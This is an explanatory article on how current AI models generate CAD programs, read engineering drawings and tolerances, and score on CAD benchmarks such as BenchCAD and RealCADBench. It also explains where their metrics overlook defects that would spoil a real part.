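# Automating computer-aided design and engineering drawing with AI: what current systems can and cannot do with diagrams

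## What a CAD model, an engineering drawing and a schematic contain

Engineers use computer-aided design (CAD) software to build an exact model or drawing of an object before anyone makes it. They design almost all manufactured things this way, from machine parts and circuit boards to buildings. For decades people did this work by hand, sketching outlines with a mouse and typing in sizes. General AI models, such as those behind Claude and ChatGPT, now do some of it by writing programs that define parts, reading and editing drawings, laying out circuit boards and operating the design software. The reliability of the results depends on the kind of document, because solid models, dimensioned drawings, circuit schematics and floor plans contain different information and are prone to different errors.

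Most of the differences show up in a simple part, such as a steel plate 100 mm wide, 50 mm deep and 10 mm thick, with four 9 mm holes for 8 mm bolts. The centre of each hole is 10 mm from the two nearest edges, so the centres of the left and right pairs are 80 mm apart.

### The plate as a solid

The crudest way to store the plate is as a mesh, a surface made of flat triangles. STL, the usual file format for 3D printing, works this way. According to the Library of Congress' *STL (STereoLithography) File Format Family*, the file contains the coordinates of each triangle's three corners and an arrow pointing out of the solid. A plate without holes needs twelve triangles. Approximating each round hole with 32 straight segments raises the total to 540, and the wall of each hole still lies up to 0.02 mm inside the true circle. The file doesn't record that the plate has four holes or that they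 are 9 mm in diameter, so a program that needs the diameter has to estimate it from the triangles.

A boundary representation (B-rep) describes the same solid exactly, by its faces, edges and corners. *CadQuery Documentation* (Cowden, 2026), the manual of a free CAD library for Python, defines an edge as a curve joining points, a face as a surface enclosed by edges, and a solid as a closed shell of faces. The plate has ten faces, six flat and four cylindrical, and each cylindrical face has a radius of exactly 4.5 mm. Engineers commonly pass B-reps between programs as STEP (ISO 10303) files, which NIST, the US standards institute, describes as a widely adopted standard for exchanging CAD data.

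Most engineers do their daily work one level up, on a parametric model. This stores the shape as a sequence of operations with named dimensions, and the software recomputes the B-rep whenever a number changes. In words, the plate's program could run like this:

1. Set the width to 100, the depth to 50, the thickness to 10, the hole diameter to 9 and the edge distance to 10.
2. Make a block of that width, depth and thickness.
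3. On the block's top face, draw a centred guide rectangle, smaller than the face by twice the edge distance in each direction.
4. Drill a hole of the set diameter through the block at each corner of the guide rectangle.

Cowden's manual builds a bearing block with corner holes in nearly this way, with fewer than thirty lines of Python. Software can always turn such a program into a B-rep. Wu, Xiao and Zheng (2021) point out in *DeepCAD* that recovering the program from a B-rep is hard, because different sequences of commands can produce the same solid.

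### What happens when the plate gets wider

That last point matters as soon as somebody changes the part. Suppose the plate must grow from 100 to 140 mm. In the program above, an engineer changes one number, the guide rectangle grows with the plate, and the holes end up 10 mm from the new edges. Now suppose the author of the program had skipped the guide rectangle and typed in the coordinates of the four holes. At 100 mm the two programs produce identical solids. At 140 mm they do not:

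| How the program places the holes | Left and right hole centres, from the plate's middle | Distance to the left and right edges |
|---|---|---|
| Any method, plate at 100 mm | −40 and +40 mm | 10 and 10 mm |
| By edge distance, plate at 140 mm | −60 and +60 mm | 10 and 10 mm |
| By fixed coordinates from the middle, plate at 140 mm | −40 and +40 mm | 30 and 30 mm |
| By fixed coordinates from the left edge, plate at 140 mm | −60 and +20 mm | 10 and 50 mm |

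These programs differ in what engineers call design intent, the relations the designer wants kept when dimensions change. *Aligning Constraint Generation with Design Intent in Parametric CAD* (2025) quotes a definition, "a CAD model's anticipated behavior when altered". Design intent also matters for thickness. If the plate grows to 12 mm thick, a hole defined as "through the block" still goes all the way through, while a hole with a typed depth of 10 mm stops 2 mm short of the far side.

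Neither the table nor the original 100 mm solid shows which row is right. If the plate bolts to a machine whose threaded holes sit 80 mm apart, then holes that follow the edges are a mistake, and the designer wants the third row. *From XR Sketches to CAD* (2026), which covers turning sketches made in virtual or augmented reality into CAD models, therefore concludes that an AI system may need to ask the designer before making a change.

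Comparing the shapes does not reveal much either. The plates in the second and third rows share about 93 per cent of the volume they cover together, a measure called intersection over union (IoU), but none of their holes are in the same place. In *BenchCAD*, a test of AI models on machine parts, Zhang, Liu and colleagues (2026) write that such geometry "passes the eye but fails the caliper".

*A Design-Intent-Preserving Agent Harness for Parametric CAD Modeling* (Cheng, Zhai and colleagues, 2026) describes two ways to record design intent in a CAD model. A command can refer to an existing face, edge or corner, so that the new feature moves with it. Constraints in a flat sketch can also tie a line or circle to geometry elsewhere in the part, for example by keeping a circle's centre on a projected corner. A reference can still pick out the wrong face when the part changes. Scripts often select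 "the highest face", which works for a bare plate. If a raised block is added in the middle before drilling, the highest face becomes the top of that block, and the guide rectangle for the holes ends up in the wrong place.

### What the drawing adds

A solid model gives a part's exact dimensions, but a machinist also needs to know how far the real part may deviate from them, because no machine cuts exactly 80 mm. This permitted deviation is called the tolerance. It traditionally appears on a drawing, which shows flat views of the part labelled with sizes. The plate's drawing might give the distance between the left and right holes as 80 ± 0.2 mm, so a plate that measures 79.8 or 80.2 mm passes and one that measures 80.3 mm is scrap. The B-rep gives the same distance only as 80 mm. CAD programs can attach tolerances to a solid as annotations, but somebody has to choose them based on what the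 plate bolts to and how, which can't be determined from the plate's shape alone.

Every dimension needs a tolerance, according to *Engineering Fabrication, Construction, and Architectural Drawings* (1993), part of a US Department of Energy training handbook. The tolerance may appear beside the number, or a note or the title block (the panel of general information on the sheet) may set one for the whole drawing. Some drawings rely on custom instead. House plans usually give no tolerances because everyone assumes the carpenter's normal 1/8 to 1/4 inch (3 to 6 mm). A reader who sees only "80" on a drawing therefore has to find the tolerance elsewhere on the sheet or know the custom that applies.

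Drawings also use conventions that don't show an object as it looks. According to a blueprint-reading manual from the U.S. Department of Defense, drawings seldom show the true helix of a spring and usually substitute straight lines. A number in the angle of a check mark gives the roughness of a surface in millionths of an inch. The manual names a standard, Y14.5, for dimensions and tolerances on American prints, whether drawn by hand or with CAD. A drawing is correct if a shop following these conventions can read from it, without contradictions, every size and tolerance needed to make the part the designer intended.

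### Schematics and floor plans

Now bolt a small indicator lamp to the plate. Its wiring calls for a schematic, a diagram in which symbols stand for components and lines for electrical connections. The layout of a schematic has no physical meaning: an engineer can slide the symbols anywhere on the page and the circuit stays the same, provided the lines still join the same pins. What the schematic states is its netlist, the list of which component pins connect to each other. For a battery, a resistor and a light-emitting diode (LED), the netlist has three entries:

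- the battery's positive terminal and the resistor's first pin;
- the resistor's second pin and the LED's positive pin;
- the LED's negative pin and the battery's negative terminal.

Move one line to the neighbouring pin and the drawing looks almost unchanged, but it describes a different circuit.

Because a netlist is explicit, a program can test it. A rule check is a fixed program that compares a design with a list of rules. Electrical rule checks (ERC) cover schematics and report problems such as an unconnected pin or two outputs that drive the same wire. Design rule checks (DRC) cover the layout of the physical circuit board, including the minimum gap between copper tracks. These checks catch many mistakes with little computation, but they don't test whether the circuit does its intended job. If the LED's two pins are swapped, the LED will not light, but an ordinary ERC will usually pass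 the schematic because every pin still has a connection.

A floor plan shows a building from above, cut horizontally through its walls so that every door and window is visible. The University of Maryland's *Understanding Floor Plans* (2024) lists its main elements as exterior and interior walls, windows, doors and dimensions. Part of a correct plan resembles a netlist, in that it shows which rooms exist and which doors join them. The rest is measurements, which the reader needs the scale to interpret. At 1:50, a door 900 mm wide is drawn 18 mm wide. A plan can have the right rooms and doors but be useless to a builder because its proportions are wrong, or have accurate walls but leave a bedroom without a door. The title block gives the scale and the names or initials of the people who drew, checked and approved the sheet.

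### A picture of a drawing and the file behind it

All of these documents also circulate as images, such as scans, screenshots and photographs. In a scan of the plate's drawing, "80 ± 0.2" and the arrows on either side of it are stored only as dark pixels. A person sees at once that the number applies to the two holes, but software has to recognise the characters and then follow the arrows to the right features.

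The CAD file of the same drawing stores each circle as a centre and a radius and each line as two end points. It can also store the dimension as an object attached to the two hole centres, so that the number updates when the holes move. Likewise, a schematic's netlist and the plate's parametric program store structure that an image of the schematic or a rendering of the plate does not. An AI model given the structured file can look up values that it would otherwise have to infer from pixels. Structure matters just as much for output, because a file that looks right may lack the structure that the next person needs.

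### How an AI model produces a design

Early research trained specialised networks. DeepCAD (Wu et al., 2021) learned from 178,238 CAD models written as sequences of sketch and extrude commands, and it generated new sequences. It rounded each number to one of 256 levels, which gives steps of about 0.4 mm on a 100 mm plate. Research has since shifted mainly to general AI models that write CAD code and, more recently, to agents that run the code, look at the result and revise it.

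The most direct way to generate a CAD model with AI is to have a language model write code. The user describes a part in ordinary language, and the language model writes a script in a CAD scripting language such as CadQuery or OpenSCAD. *Clarify Before You Draw* (2026) attributes CadQuery's popularity for this purpose partly to its use of Python, which language models write well. Running the script produces the solid, which the user can export as STEP for another CAD program or as STL for a 3D printer. A script that runs may still describe the wrong part. One sample request in *Foundation Models for Automatic CAD Generation* (2026) is for a 150 × 100 × 4 mm plate with six equally spaced holes on a centred circle 60 mm in diameter. If a language model uses 60 mm as the radius, and the first hole lies on the plate's long axis, four of the six hole centres fall about 2 mm off the plate. CadQuery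 will cut notches in the plate's edges at those points without raising an error.

An AI model can also work through a design program's interface for other software. In August 2026 the CAD company PTC (2026) released a connector that lets Claude, ChatGPT or Gemini write, test and debug features in FeatureScript, the internal language of its Onshape program. PTC calls the approach "text-to-code-to-CAD", and its announcement gives no success rates. *Is Text-to-Code a Precursor to Text-to-CAD?* (Wong, 2026) shows one product of such prompting, a reusable feature for garden-hose threads.

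Cheng and colleagues use an interface in a more controlled way, with the free program FreeCAD. At each step their harness, the software that gives a model tools and feeds results back, sends a vision-language model (one that takes images as well as text) a picture of the part so far, with identity tags on its edges, and a table of the geometry. The model picks one of 16 command types and names the faces or edges it applies to. It then inspects a preview and either accepts the step or starts it again. To test design intent, the researchers increased every extrusion depth in the finished models by 10 per cent. Their system improved the overlap with the correct edited shape by 7.0 per cent on one set of parts and 4.2 per cent on another. This is a mild edit. On the bolt plate it would deepen the block and the holes together without changing the hole spacing, so it would not reveal the error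 in the table above.

When a program has no suitable programming interface, an agent can operate it through the screen, as a person does. The harness sends the model a screenshot, the model returns a mouse click or keystroke, and the cycle repeats. In principle, this works with any software, and it can produce a native file with its full history of operations. It also introduces errors, because the model has to find the right button and point on the screen, and a click a few pixels off can attach a dimension to the wrong edge.

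Image generators produce only pictures. An AI-generated image of the plate's drawing may have crisp lines and a neat title block, but show the label "80 ± 0.2" between two circles that are 65 mm apart at the scale of the rest of the drawing. A rule check cannot detect the conflict until a person or another program converts the pixels into geometry.

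## BenchCAD: rebuilding machine parts from pictures

AI companies now quote scores on BenchCAD in their technical reports for new models. Zhang and colleagues released the test in May 2026. In its main task, a model gets a picture of a machine part, with no written description, and must write a CadQuery program that rebuilds it. Over the year, the best score on this task rose from a little over 0.2 to 0.96 out of 1. That rise may matter less to a workshop, because a program can score quite well despite mistakes that would ruin the part.

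### The parts and the task

BenchCAD's parts are generated by code rather than collected from factories. Domain experts wrote a small Python module for each of 106 part families, including bevel gears, flanges, bolts, twist drills and compression springs. Each module contains the family's named dimensions, their limits and the code that builds the solid, so choosing new values produces a new part. The values for 52 of the families come from 47 published standards, issued by bodies such as ISO and Germany's DIN. Twist drills, for example, take their diameters from a table in DIN 338. The other 54 families, such as twisted brackets and lobed knobs, have no formal standard and follow comparable rules of proportion.

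Each family comes in easy, medium and hard versions. An easy coil spring has evenly spaced turns and plain ends, while a hard one has uneven spacing and ends that sit flat.

Zhang and colleagues ran every program and discarded those that crashed, took more than 30 seconds or produced a solid with no volume. An expert then checked a picture of each remaining part, leaving 17,900 approved programs. These checks make the reference shapes trustworthy, but the parts are still simpler than those in real engineering documents, and they carry no manufacturing tolerances or assembly information. The researchers also warn that a gear whose dimensions fall within a standard's range may still break the standard's other requirements.

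In the image-to-code task, the model receives one image with four views of a part, scaled so that its longest side has length 1. It must reply with only code. In the original version, it has one attempt and is not shown the solid its program produces. A fixed program then runs the code and compares the result with the reference part.

### What voxel IoU rewards

The main measure of that comparison is voxel IoU (intersection over union). The scorer centres both solids, scales them to the same size and splits the space around them into a grid of small cubes, or voxels, with 64 along each side. It then divides the number of voxels that both solids fill by the number that at least one fills. Identical solids score 1 and solids that don't overlap score 0. The bolt plate from the previous section, 100 × 50 × 10 mm with four 9 mm holes, illustrates how the measure scores different mistakes. The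 figures below come from exact volumes, so a voxel grid would give slightly different values.

| Part that the model builds | IoU with the correct plate |
|---|---|
| Correct plate, but every dimension doubled | 1.00 |
| Holes 8 mm wide, too tight for the 8 mm bolts | 0.99 |
| No holes at all | 0.95 |
| Four 9 mm holes, all in the wrong places | 0.90 |
| Correct holes, but the plate is 9 mm thick | 0.90 |
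| Correct plate, standing on its long edge | 0.12 |

The undrilled plate can't be bolted to anything, but it scores 0.95 because the holes make up only 5 per cent of the block. With 6 mm holes, the same omission would score 0.98. Leaving the holes out also scores better than drilling them in the wrong places, since a misplaced hole removes material that should be there and leaves material that shouldn't. The lowest score in the table goes to a plate with the correct shape but the wrong orientation, which a machinist would only need to lay flat.

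The grid represents small features least accurately. If it just spans the plate, each cube is about 1.6 mm wide, so a 1 mm bevel along an edge is smaller than one cube.

The same thing happens with real models. In an exercise on editing existing programs, the models had to cut a 40 mm bore through a motor end cap. Zhang and colleagues examined four models, and three of them widened the hole in the base but left the raised centre above it solid, so no shaft could pass through. Their IoU was 0.961, while returning the original part unchanged would have scored 0.941.

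BenchCAD therefore also reports whether a program used the essential operations for its part, such as a sweep along a helix for a spring. It measures surface distance and the share of programs that ran. Most public discussion, though, is about the headline number.

### The first results

BenchCAD includes 2,400 questions that test whether models understand a part, without asking them to build it. The questions have numeric answers, such as how many teeth a gear has or how the diameter at the root of its teeth compares with the diameter at the tips. Models answer each question twice, once from pictures of the part and once from its CadQuery code.

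The best score with pictures was 0.587, from Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro. The best score with the code was 0.838, from the same model in its "thinking" mode, in which it reasons at length before answering. So the models could handle most of the questions when the dimensions were written out, but scored much lower when they had to get them from an image.

Even 0.587 somewhat overstates the models' ability, because a model given a blank image scored 0.375 by guessing plausible values for typical parts. On questions about engineering parameters, Claude Opus 4.7 scored 0.426 with real pictures, compared with 0.418 for a blank image. The paper describes its marking inconsistently. The main text describes a 5 per cent margin for ratios and exact matches for whole numbers, while the appendix on reproducing the results describes an average ratio between the model's answer and the right one. The second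 method would give partial credit for wrong guesses, which would help explain the high blank-image scores.

The pattern reversed on spatial reasoning questions, where Gemini 3.1 Pro scored 0.688 with pictures and 0.537 with code. This is probably because code lists operations in order, so the model has to work out where they all end up in space, while a picture shows this directly.

The large general models did badly when they had to write the program. The GPT-5.3, Claude and Gemini models had average IoUs between 0.20 and 0.28, and about 30 per cent of GPT-5.3's programs failed to run. OpenAI's older o3 averaged 0.50, but only 5.6 per cent of its programs ran. The averages must exclude failed programs, because counting each failure as zero would limit o3's average to at most 0.056.

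Here too, the pictures helped the models little. Removing three of the four views lowered one model's overall score only from 0.240 to 0.215.

CADEvolve v3, a small specialised model, reproduced shapes more accurately than every large model, with an IoU of 0.75. But it used only 37 per cent of the essential operations, a lower share than most of the large models. Its training had concentrated on simpler building steps, and it could often fill about the right space without building the part as an engineer would.

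GPT-5.3 also relied on simple steps. Its programs contained an extrusion (a flat outline pushed into a solid) in 83 per cent of the cases where the reference program had one. The rate was 14 per cent for revolves, in which an outline spins around an axis, and 9 per cent for chamfers, or bevelled edges. It produced none of the 25 rounded edges.

### A bolt, a cap, a bracket and a spring

Four failures from the image-to-code task show what is behind these averages.

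The simplest part is a hex-head bolt. GPT-5.3 built the head and shank in roughly the right proportions but left out the thread and the chamfer on the head. It also miscounted the chamfers when asked about them directly, which suggests that it missed them in the picture and didn't just fail to code them. The missing thread is perhaps the lesser fault, because engineers often leave threads out of a solid model and specify them in a note, but there was no such note here.

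For a bearing retainer cap, the model captured several of the fine features but drew the outline on the horizontal plane and extruded it upwards, whereas the reference part is extruded sideways from a vertical plane. To see how common this mistake is, the researchers turned generated parts into all 24 orientations that a cube allows and kept the best IoU. For GPT-4o's parts, this added 0.05 on average when the correct starting plane was horizontal, and 0.23 and 0.21 when it was one of the two vertical planes. The researchers attribute the mistake to published CAD code, most of which starts on the horizontal plane. A part facing the wrong way is easy to rotate by itself, but inside an assembly it would collide with its neighbours. The cap also had wrong proportions in several places, which rotation would not fix.

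The model's failure on the bracket is more basic. The bracket's two ends lie at right angles, and a twisted section joins them. The model wrote a program for two perpendicular brackets and never called the operation that extrudes an outline while rotating it. It evidently detected the two directions but did not match the twisted section to a command. Older public collections of CAD code consist mostly of straight extrusions, so a model trained on them would have had few, if any, examples of this command.

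A non-engineer would be most likely to accept the model's version of the coil spring, a part made to the German standard DIN 2095. In the correct part, the turns are closer together near each end, so the last turn lies flat and gives the spring a level surface to stand on. The model recognised a spring and chose the right operation, a sweep along a helix, but it spaced the turns evenly and got the cross-section wrong. A spring with evenly spaced turns and no flat ends rests on the tip of its wire and tends to lean under load. Someone who knows the standard would expect the flat ends before looking at the picture.

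### Part families left out of training

Models may be able to learn these conventions from more examples. Zhang and colleagues trained a small open model, Qwen3-VL-2B, on their own parts. They first taught it to imitate correct programs, then rewarded it for IoU and for using the essential operations. Training raised its average IoU from 0.003 to 0.752, far above that of any of the large models in May.

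In a separate run, the researchers removed ten families of parts from the training data. The model averaged 0.757 on parts from the remaining families and 0.464 on the ten it had never seen, where it used 34 per cent of the essential operations. A model trained on all the families scored 0.761 on the same ten and used 99 per cent of the essential operations. Every program for the unfamiliar parts ran without an error, so a user would have had no warning that the results were less accurate.

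The model in this experiment has about two billion parameters, far fewer than Claude or GPT. A larger model has been trained on far more mechanical engineering material and may do better on a new family of parts. The same experiment is hard to run on large models because only the companies that train them can decide what to leave out of the training data. The result does show how much a score on this kind of test can depend on training with similar parts. All 17,900 programs have been free to download since the release, so later models could have trained on them.

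### The rise in scores during 2026

The large models soon rose above 0.28. *Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5 Capabilities*, a review of two Anthropic models, gives a score of 27.3 per cent for the earlier Claude Opus 4.8. Stevenson (2026), who covers 3D printing for the news site Fabbaloo, writes in *AI CAD Models Approach 100% Accuracy on BenchCAD Benchmark* that scores were in the low 20s at the start of the year and that OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra had reached 95.9 per cent by September.

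A new version of BenchCAD replaced the original once models were scoring close to the maximum. In the summer, Zhang and colleagues had frozen version 1.0 and were preparing a 2.0 in which models could use tools, run their code and revise it over several turns. Version 2.1 has a core of 100 cases in six tasks, which include rebuilding parts and whole assemblies from engineering drawings or rendered views, and wiring circuit boards (Stevenson, 2026, *BenchCAD’s Latest Score Suggests a Very Fast AI-CAD Future*). EconoTimes' *Diode Computers Builds Three Devices From Claude Fable 5.2 Designs* (2026) reported that Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 scored 0.835 on version 2.1 in November, and that Diode Computers had built three electronic devices from the model's designs.

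Someone who put the September and November numbers on one chart would conclude that AI had become worse at CAD. Four scores from two neighbouring Claude models show why that chart would be wrong:

| Model | Version of BenchCAD | Software around the model | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5.1 | Original parts | Tools for checking its work | 0.843 |
| Claude Fable 5.1 | 2.1 | Claude Code | 0.444 |
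| Claude Fable 5.2 | 2.1 | Claude Code | 0.835 |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | 2.1 | BenchCAD's standard harness | 0.754 |

The top row comes from AnotherWrapper's *BenchCAD (With Tools)* (2026), a page that collects published scores, and the others come from Stevenson. Fable 5.1's score fell by almost half when the test changed. Some of the drop must be due to difficulty, since an assembly or a circuit board is harder to rebuild than a single part. Some may be due to the model's familiarity with the older, public parts, but the two effects can't be separated using the totals. The score also measures something different now, because wiring has no volume and the average in version 2.1 therefore cannot consist of voxel IoU alone.

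The harness accounts for the difference between the last two rows. Claude Code is Anthropic's own program for letting Claude write and run code, and it raised the same model's score by 0.08 on the same version. When a harness shows the model its own result, the model can retry after a crash instead of failing the case, and it can easily see when a cap faces the wrong way. Harnesses also differ in how many attempts they allow and which tools they supply, so BenchCAD's organisers say that scores from different harnesses are not comparable.

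Grading can also differ between the public leaderboard and companies' internal runs. For the leaderboard, Zhang and colleagues score the models' raw answers themselves and do not accept numbers that companies report. In June, Anthropic (2026) corrected its published account of how it had run BenchCAD on Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5. The original account described a grading change that the published runs did not yet include.

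Only the second and third rows of the table are directly comparable, because they use the same benchmark version and harness. Fable 5.2, released about two months after Fable 5.1, scored nearly twice as high on tasks much closer to an engineer's work than copying a single part.

### Do the early failures persist?

The averages show whether some of these failures have become rare, but not others. If the 95.9 per cent in September is a plain average of voxel IoU over the 106 parts that Stevenson mentions, the losses total about 4.3 points out of a possible 106. A correctly shaped plate placed on its edge loses 0.88 points, so at most four parts could contain an error that large. Wrong planes, missing twisted sections and programs that crash were common in May, and must have become rare.

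An undrilled plate loses only 0.05 points, so the same average could include up to about 85 parts with a defect of that size. GPT-6 Astra may well have made far fewer, since a model that gets the overall shape almost exactly right probably gets many of the holes right too. But a good share of the parts could have a missing bevel or a spring with badly spaced end turns without changing the average much. To find out, somebody would have to check the programs feature by feature.

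The tools in the newer harnesses should help with some of these problems. Stevenson attributes Fable 5.2's gain partly to its ability to recognise a failing layout, discard it and start again. A model that compares its own undrilled plate with the target picture has a fair chance of noticing that the holes are missing. It is less likely to notice that the 8 mm holes are the wrong size, because the difference is only 1 per cent of the plate's length. Looking again won't reveal what a hole is for or the size of the bolt.

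Written descriptions remove part of that problem because they can include exact sizes, such as "four 9 mm holes", while a picture without labels shows only how large the holes are relative to the plate. When Zhang and colleagues replaced written editing instructions with a picture of the desired result, the scores of four OpenAI models dropped by 0.40 to 0.85, depending on the kind of edit. The models could often tell that a feature had appeared or vanished, but not that a radius should now be 5.85. Even with written descriptions, which Text2CAD-Bench uses, scores fall as the shapes become more complex.

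Text can state exact dimensions but is a poor way to describe complex shapes. One sentence is enough for the bolt plate, but a twisted bracket takes a paragraph, and two readers might build different brackets from it. This may be partly why complex shapes remain hard when the input is text. Engineers have long combined the two by drawing the shape and writing the dimensions on it.

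## Reading dimensions and tolerances from engineering drawings

AI models now read the text on engineering drawings well and make most of their mistakes in connecting it to the part. A dimensioned drawing should be easier to work from than an unlabelled picture because it includes every size the machinist needs, but the reader still has to use line styles, the arrangement of the views and boxed symbols to work out which feature each number belongs to.

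### How a machinist reads the plate's drawing

The bolt plate needs two views. The top view shows a 100 × 50 mm rectangle with four circles, which could be holes, shallow recesses or raised pins. The front view, aligned with it, shows a 100 × 10 mm rectangle with two pairs of dashed lines running from the top edge to the bottom edge. Dashed lines mark edges hidden behind solid material, so the circles are holes that go all the way through. If the dashed lines stopped 6 mm below the top edge, the holes would be 6 mm deep.

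The position of a view on the sheet also indicates which side of the part it shows. American drawings normally put the view from the right on the right-hand side, while European and Chinese drawings usually put it on the left. A small cone symbol in the title block shows which convention applies. A reader who applies the wrong one builds a mirror image of the part, which doesn't matter for the symmetrical bolt plate but makes a left-hand bracket unusable.

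When a part has so many internal edges that the dashed lines are hard to tell apart, the drafter adds a section view, which shows the part as if sawn along a marked line, with diagonal hatching on the cut material. If the plate's holes had a wider recess for the bolt heads, a section through one hole would show both diameters and the depth of the recess in solid lines.

Each size is written on a thin line with arrowheads, and other thin lines connect that line to the feature it measures. The label "4× ⌀9" may point to only one hole but applies to all four. A drawing normally gives each size only once, so the machinist takes the thickness from the front view and the hole spacing from the top view. The number 10 appears three times on this drawing, once for the thickness and twice for the distances from a hole to two edges, and only the lines around each "10" show which size it gives.

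### A position tolerance on one hole

The label "80 ± 0.2" limits the distance between two holes but does not control where the pair sits on the plate. For that, engineers use geometric dimensioning and tolerancing (GD&T), a system of symbols that limits the shape and position of features relative to chosen surfaces. Suppose the drawing allows hole diameters from 9.0 to 9.2 mm and adds a row of boxes under the label. The boxes contain a crosshair, "⌀0.4" followed by a circled M, and the letters A, B and C. An inspector checks the front left hole in five steps:

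1. Find the surfaces marked A, B and C, called datums. Here A is the underside, B the long front edge and C the left edge. The inspector rests the plate on A, pushes it against B and then slides it until it touches C.
2. Find the ideal centre. Two boxed dimensions on the drawing, 10 and 10, put it exactly 10 mm from B and 10 mm from C. Boxed dimensions have no tolerance of their own.
3. Work out the permitted zone. The crosshair means position, and "⌀0.4" is a cylinder 0.4 mm across around the ideal centre. The hole's axis must stay inside it, so it may be at most 0.2 mm off in any direction.
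4. Measure the hole. If its centre is 10.15 mm from C and 10.18 mm from B, it is off by √(0.15² + 0.18²) = 0.234 mm. Doubling this for comparison with the zone's diameter gives 0.469 mm, which is more than 0.4.
5. Apply the circled M. It ties the 0.4 mm to the smallest permitted hole, 9.0 mm, and lets the zone grow by any extra diameter. This hole measures 9.1 mm, so the zone is 0.5 mm across and the hole passes.

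The extra allowance makes sense because a bigger hole leaves the bolt more room. Even the smallest hole in the worst permitted position leaves a clear space 8.6 mm wide around the ideal centre, so an 8 mm bolt fits with 0.6 mm to spare for errors in the threaded holes underneath.

A reader can copy every character in those boxes correctly and still get the hole wrong. Someone who takes 0.4 as a radius accepts holes twice as far off as the designer allowed, and someone who ignores the M rejects the good plate in the example. The order of the letters matters too. If the plate's edges are 0.2° out of square, measuring from C before B shifts a hole at one end by about 0.3 mm, which is more than the permitted error. Beary (2026), in *Why Most Engineering Drawing AI Tools Fail at GD&T*, argues that most AI tools recognise the symbols but struggle with the choice of datums and with how the parts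 fit together. Beary teaches the subject for SAE International, an engineering standards body, and the article is expert judgement rather than measurement.

### RealCADBench: industrial drawings into FreeCAD code

*RealCADBench* (Li, Huang and colleagues, 2026), from the Chinese industrial supplier JD Industrial, is the test closest to a factory's own paperwork. It contains 12,632 tasks from 19 categories of factory-automation products. Most, 11,288, start from a product photograph. Another 568 start from a text description, 373 from a rendered image, 236 from an engineering drawing and 167 from a photograph of an assembly of several parts. For every task, the model must write FreeCAD Python code, which a fixed program runs to export a solid.

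The published results cover 1,770 of these tasks, including all 236 drawings, and include four scores. The first is the share of programs that ran and produced a valid solid. The second is voxel IoU, as in BenchCAD. The third is the same overlap computed only on the cubes that contain the solid's surface, which makes it sensitive to thin walls and small details. For the fourth, a separate AI model compares pictures of the result with the original input and scores their similarity out of 100. The last three scores exclude failed programs.

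| Input | Programs that ran | Volume overlap | Surface overlap | Likeness |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Text | 56% | 0.39 | 0.11 | 64 |
| Engineering drawing | 68% | 0.28 | 0.14 | 71 |
| Product photograph | 80% | 0.41 | 0.11 | 62 |
| Rendered image | 81% | 0.54 | 0.22 | 76 |

Averaged over six large models, among them GPT-5.5, Claude Opus 4.8 and Gemini 3.1 Pro, drawings produced the lowest volume overlap of the four inputs but the second-highest likeness. Gemini did best on drawings, with an overlap of 0.34 and a likeness of 82. Kimi K3 reached almost the same overlap, 0.33, but only about 30 of its 236 programs ran.

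So the parts tended to look right but differ in volume from the reference. Errors in the references may explain part of this mismatch. The original CAD files for the drawings were usually unavailable, so Li and colleagues had AI models propose solids, which CAD practitioners then scored, and kept about 17 per cent. Any error that survived this screening would count against a model that had read the drawing correctly. Earlier datasets avoided the problem by making drawings from existing CAD models, as *CAD-from-Code* (2026) notes of Drawing2CAD, but they contain only simple shapes. Models scored highest on the rendered images in RealCADBench, which have exact references, but those images show different parts, so it is impossible to tell how much of the gap comes from the references.

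The scoring also ignores much of the information that dimensions add to a picture. As in BenchCAD, the program scales both solids to the same size, so absolute size does not count and a 1 mm error in a hole's diameter barely changes the score. It also rotates them into alignment, so a part facing the wrong way loses no marks. Tolerances have no effect because the exported mesh cannot store them. Surface overlap, however, is very strict. A face more than about one cube out of place shares no cubes with the correct face, so a score of 0.14 does not mean that 86 per cent of the surface was badly wrong.

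The models repeatedly left out thin structures and small interfaces, produced parts that no longer resembled the product, and misplaced components within assemblies. Letting a model run and revise its code fixed only some of these errors. In OpenAI's Codex harness, GPT-5.5 produced a valid result for all 25 assemblies, compared with 84 per cent without it. Its volume overlap rose from 0.21 to 0.28, but its likeness score fell from 76 to 69. The score may have fallen partly because the average now included the four assemblies that had previously failed.

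### Newer models and stricter checks

Later models have done much better on a test that checks individual dimensions. *Parametric CAD Bench v3* (Chen, Xia and Mao, 2026) includes 40 tasks in which a system gets a drawing and must save an editable FreeCAD model. One drawing shows a linkage arm 56 mm long with a 3 mm hole at one end and a 2 mm hole at the other. CAD engineers wrote the checks, which by default require each named dimension to be within 1 per cent of the correct value. For a part with ten or more named dimensions, each wrong one removes a tenth of the marks for dimensions. The shape score is also strict. The undrilled bolt plate would get no marks for volume because it is 5 per cent too large, even though its IoU with the correct plate is 0.95.

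In September 2026 the best of 13 systems, Claude Opus 5.5 in Claude Code, averaged 84.66 per cent on the drawings. The same model scored 81.77 per cent in a different harness. Its predecessor, Opus 5, scored 62.64 per cent in Claude Code and zero on five drawings, but Opus 5.5 earned marks on all five. Eight of the 13 systems, however, scored between 8 and 31 per cent.

Claude's score rose 22 points from one version to the next on identical drawings, which is strong evidence of progress. The difference from RealCADBench can't be attributed to progress alone, because the systems here had tools for checking their work and the parts were different.

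A score of 84.66 per cent does not mean that 85 per cent of the parts were right. For 34 of the 40 drawings, no system earned full marks, although a correct part built in an unusual way can lose a few marks. The 1 per cent margin is also loose by workshop standards. On the bolt plate's 80 mm hole spacing, it allows an error of 0.8 mm, four times the drawing's tolerance, so a plate could pass the check and still be scrap. The drawing tasks that BenchCAD added in October also compare results with reference geometry.

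### Text, symbols and the feature a number belongs to

Rebuilding a part requires both reading the drawing and modelling the part, so a low score doesn't show which step failed. Question-and-answer tests about drawings come closer to isolating the reading. An early one, *DesignQA* (2024), drew its questions from a student racing-car competition and tested whether models could apply the competition's written rules. Researchers have since tested individual drawing-reading skills separately.

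*MechVQA* (Kou, Shi and colleagues, 2026) contains 20,778 questions about 3,281 mechanical drawings from textbooks, handbooks and design platforms. The table gives the percentage of correct answers for four of the ten skills it tests. The researchers trained MechVL, a small model, on part of the same collection.

| Skill | Gemini 3 Pro | GPT-5 | Claude Sonnet 4.5 | MechVL |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Text and tables | 98 | 93 | 98 | 98 |
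| Dimensions and annotations | 88 | 85 | 79 | 91 |
| Locating an item on the sheet | 64 | 63 | 56 | 82 |
| Matching views | 58 | 60 | 54 | 64 |

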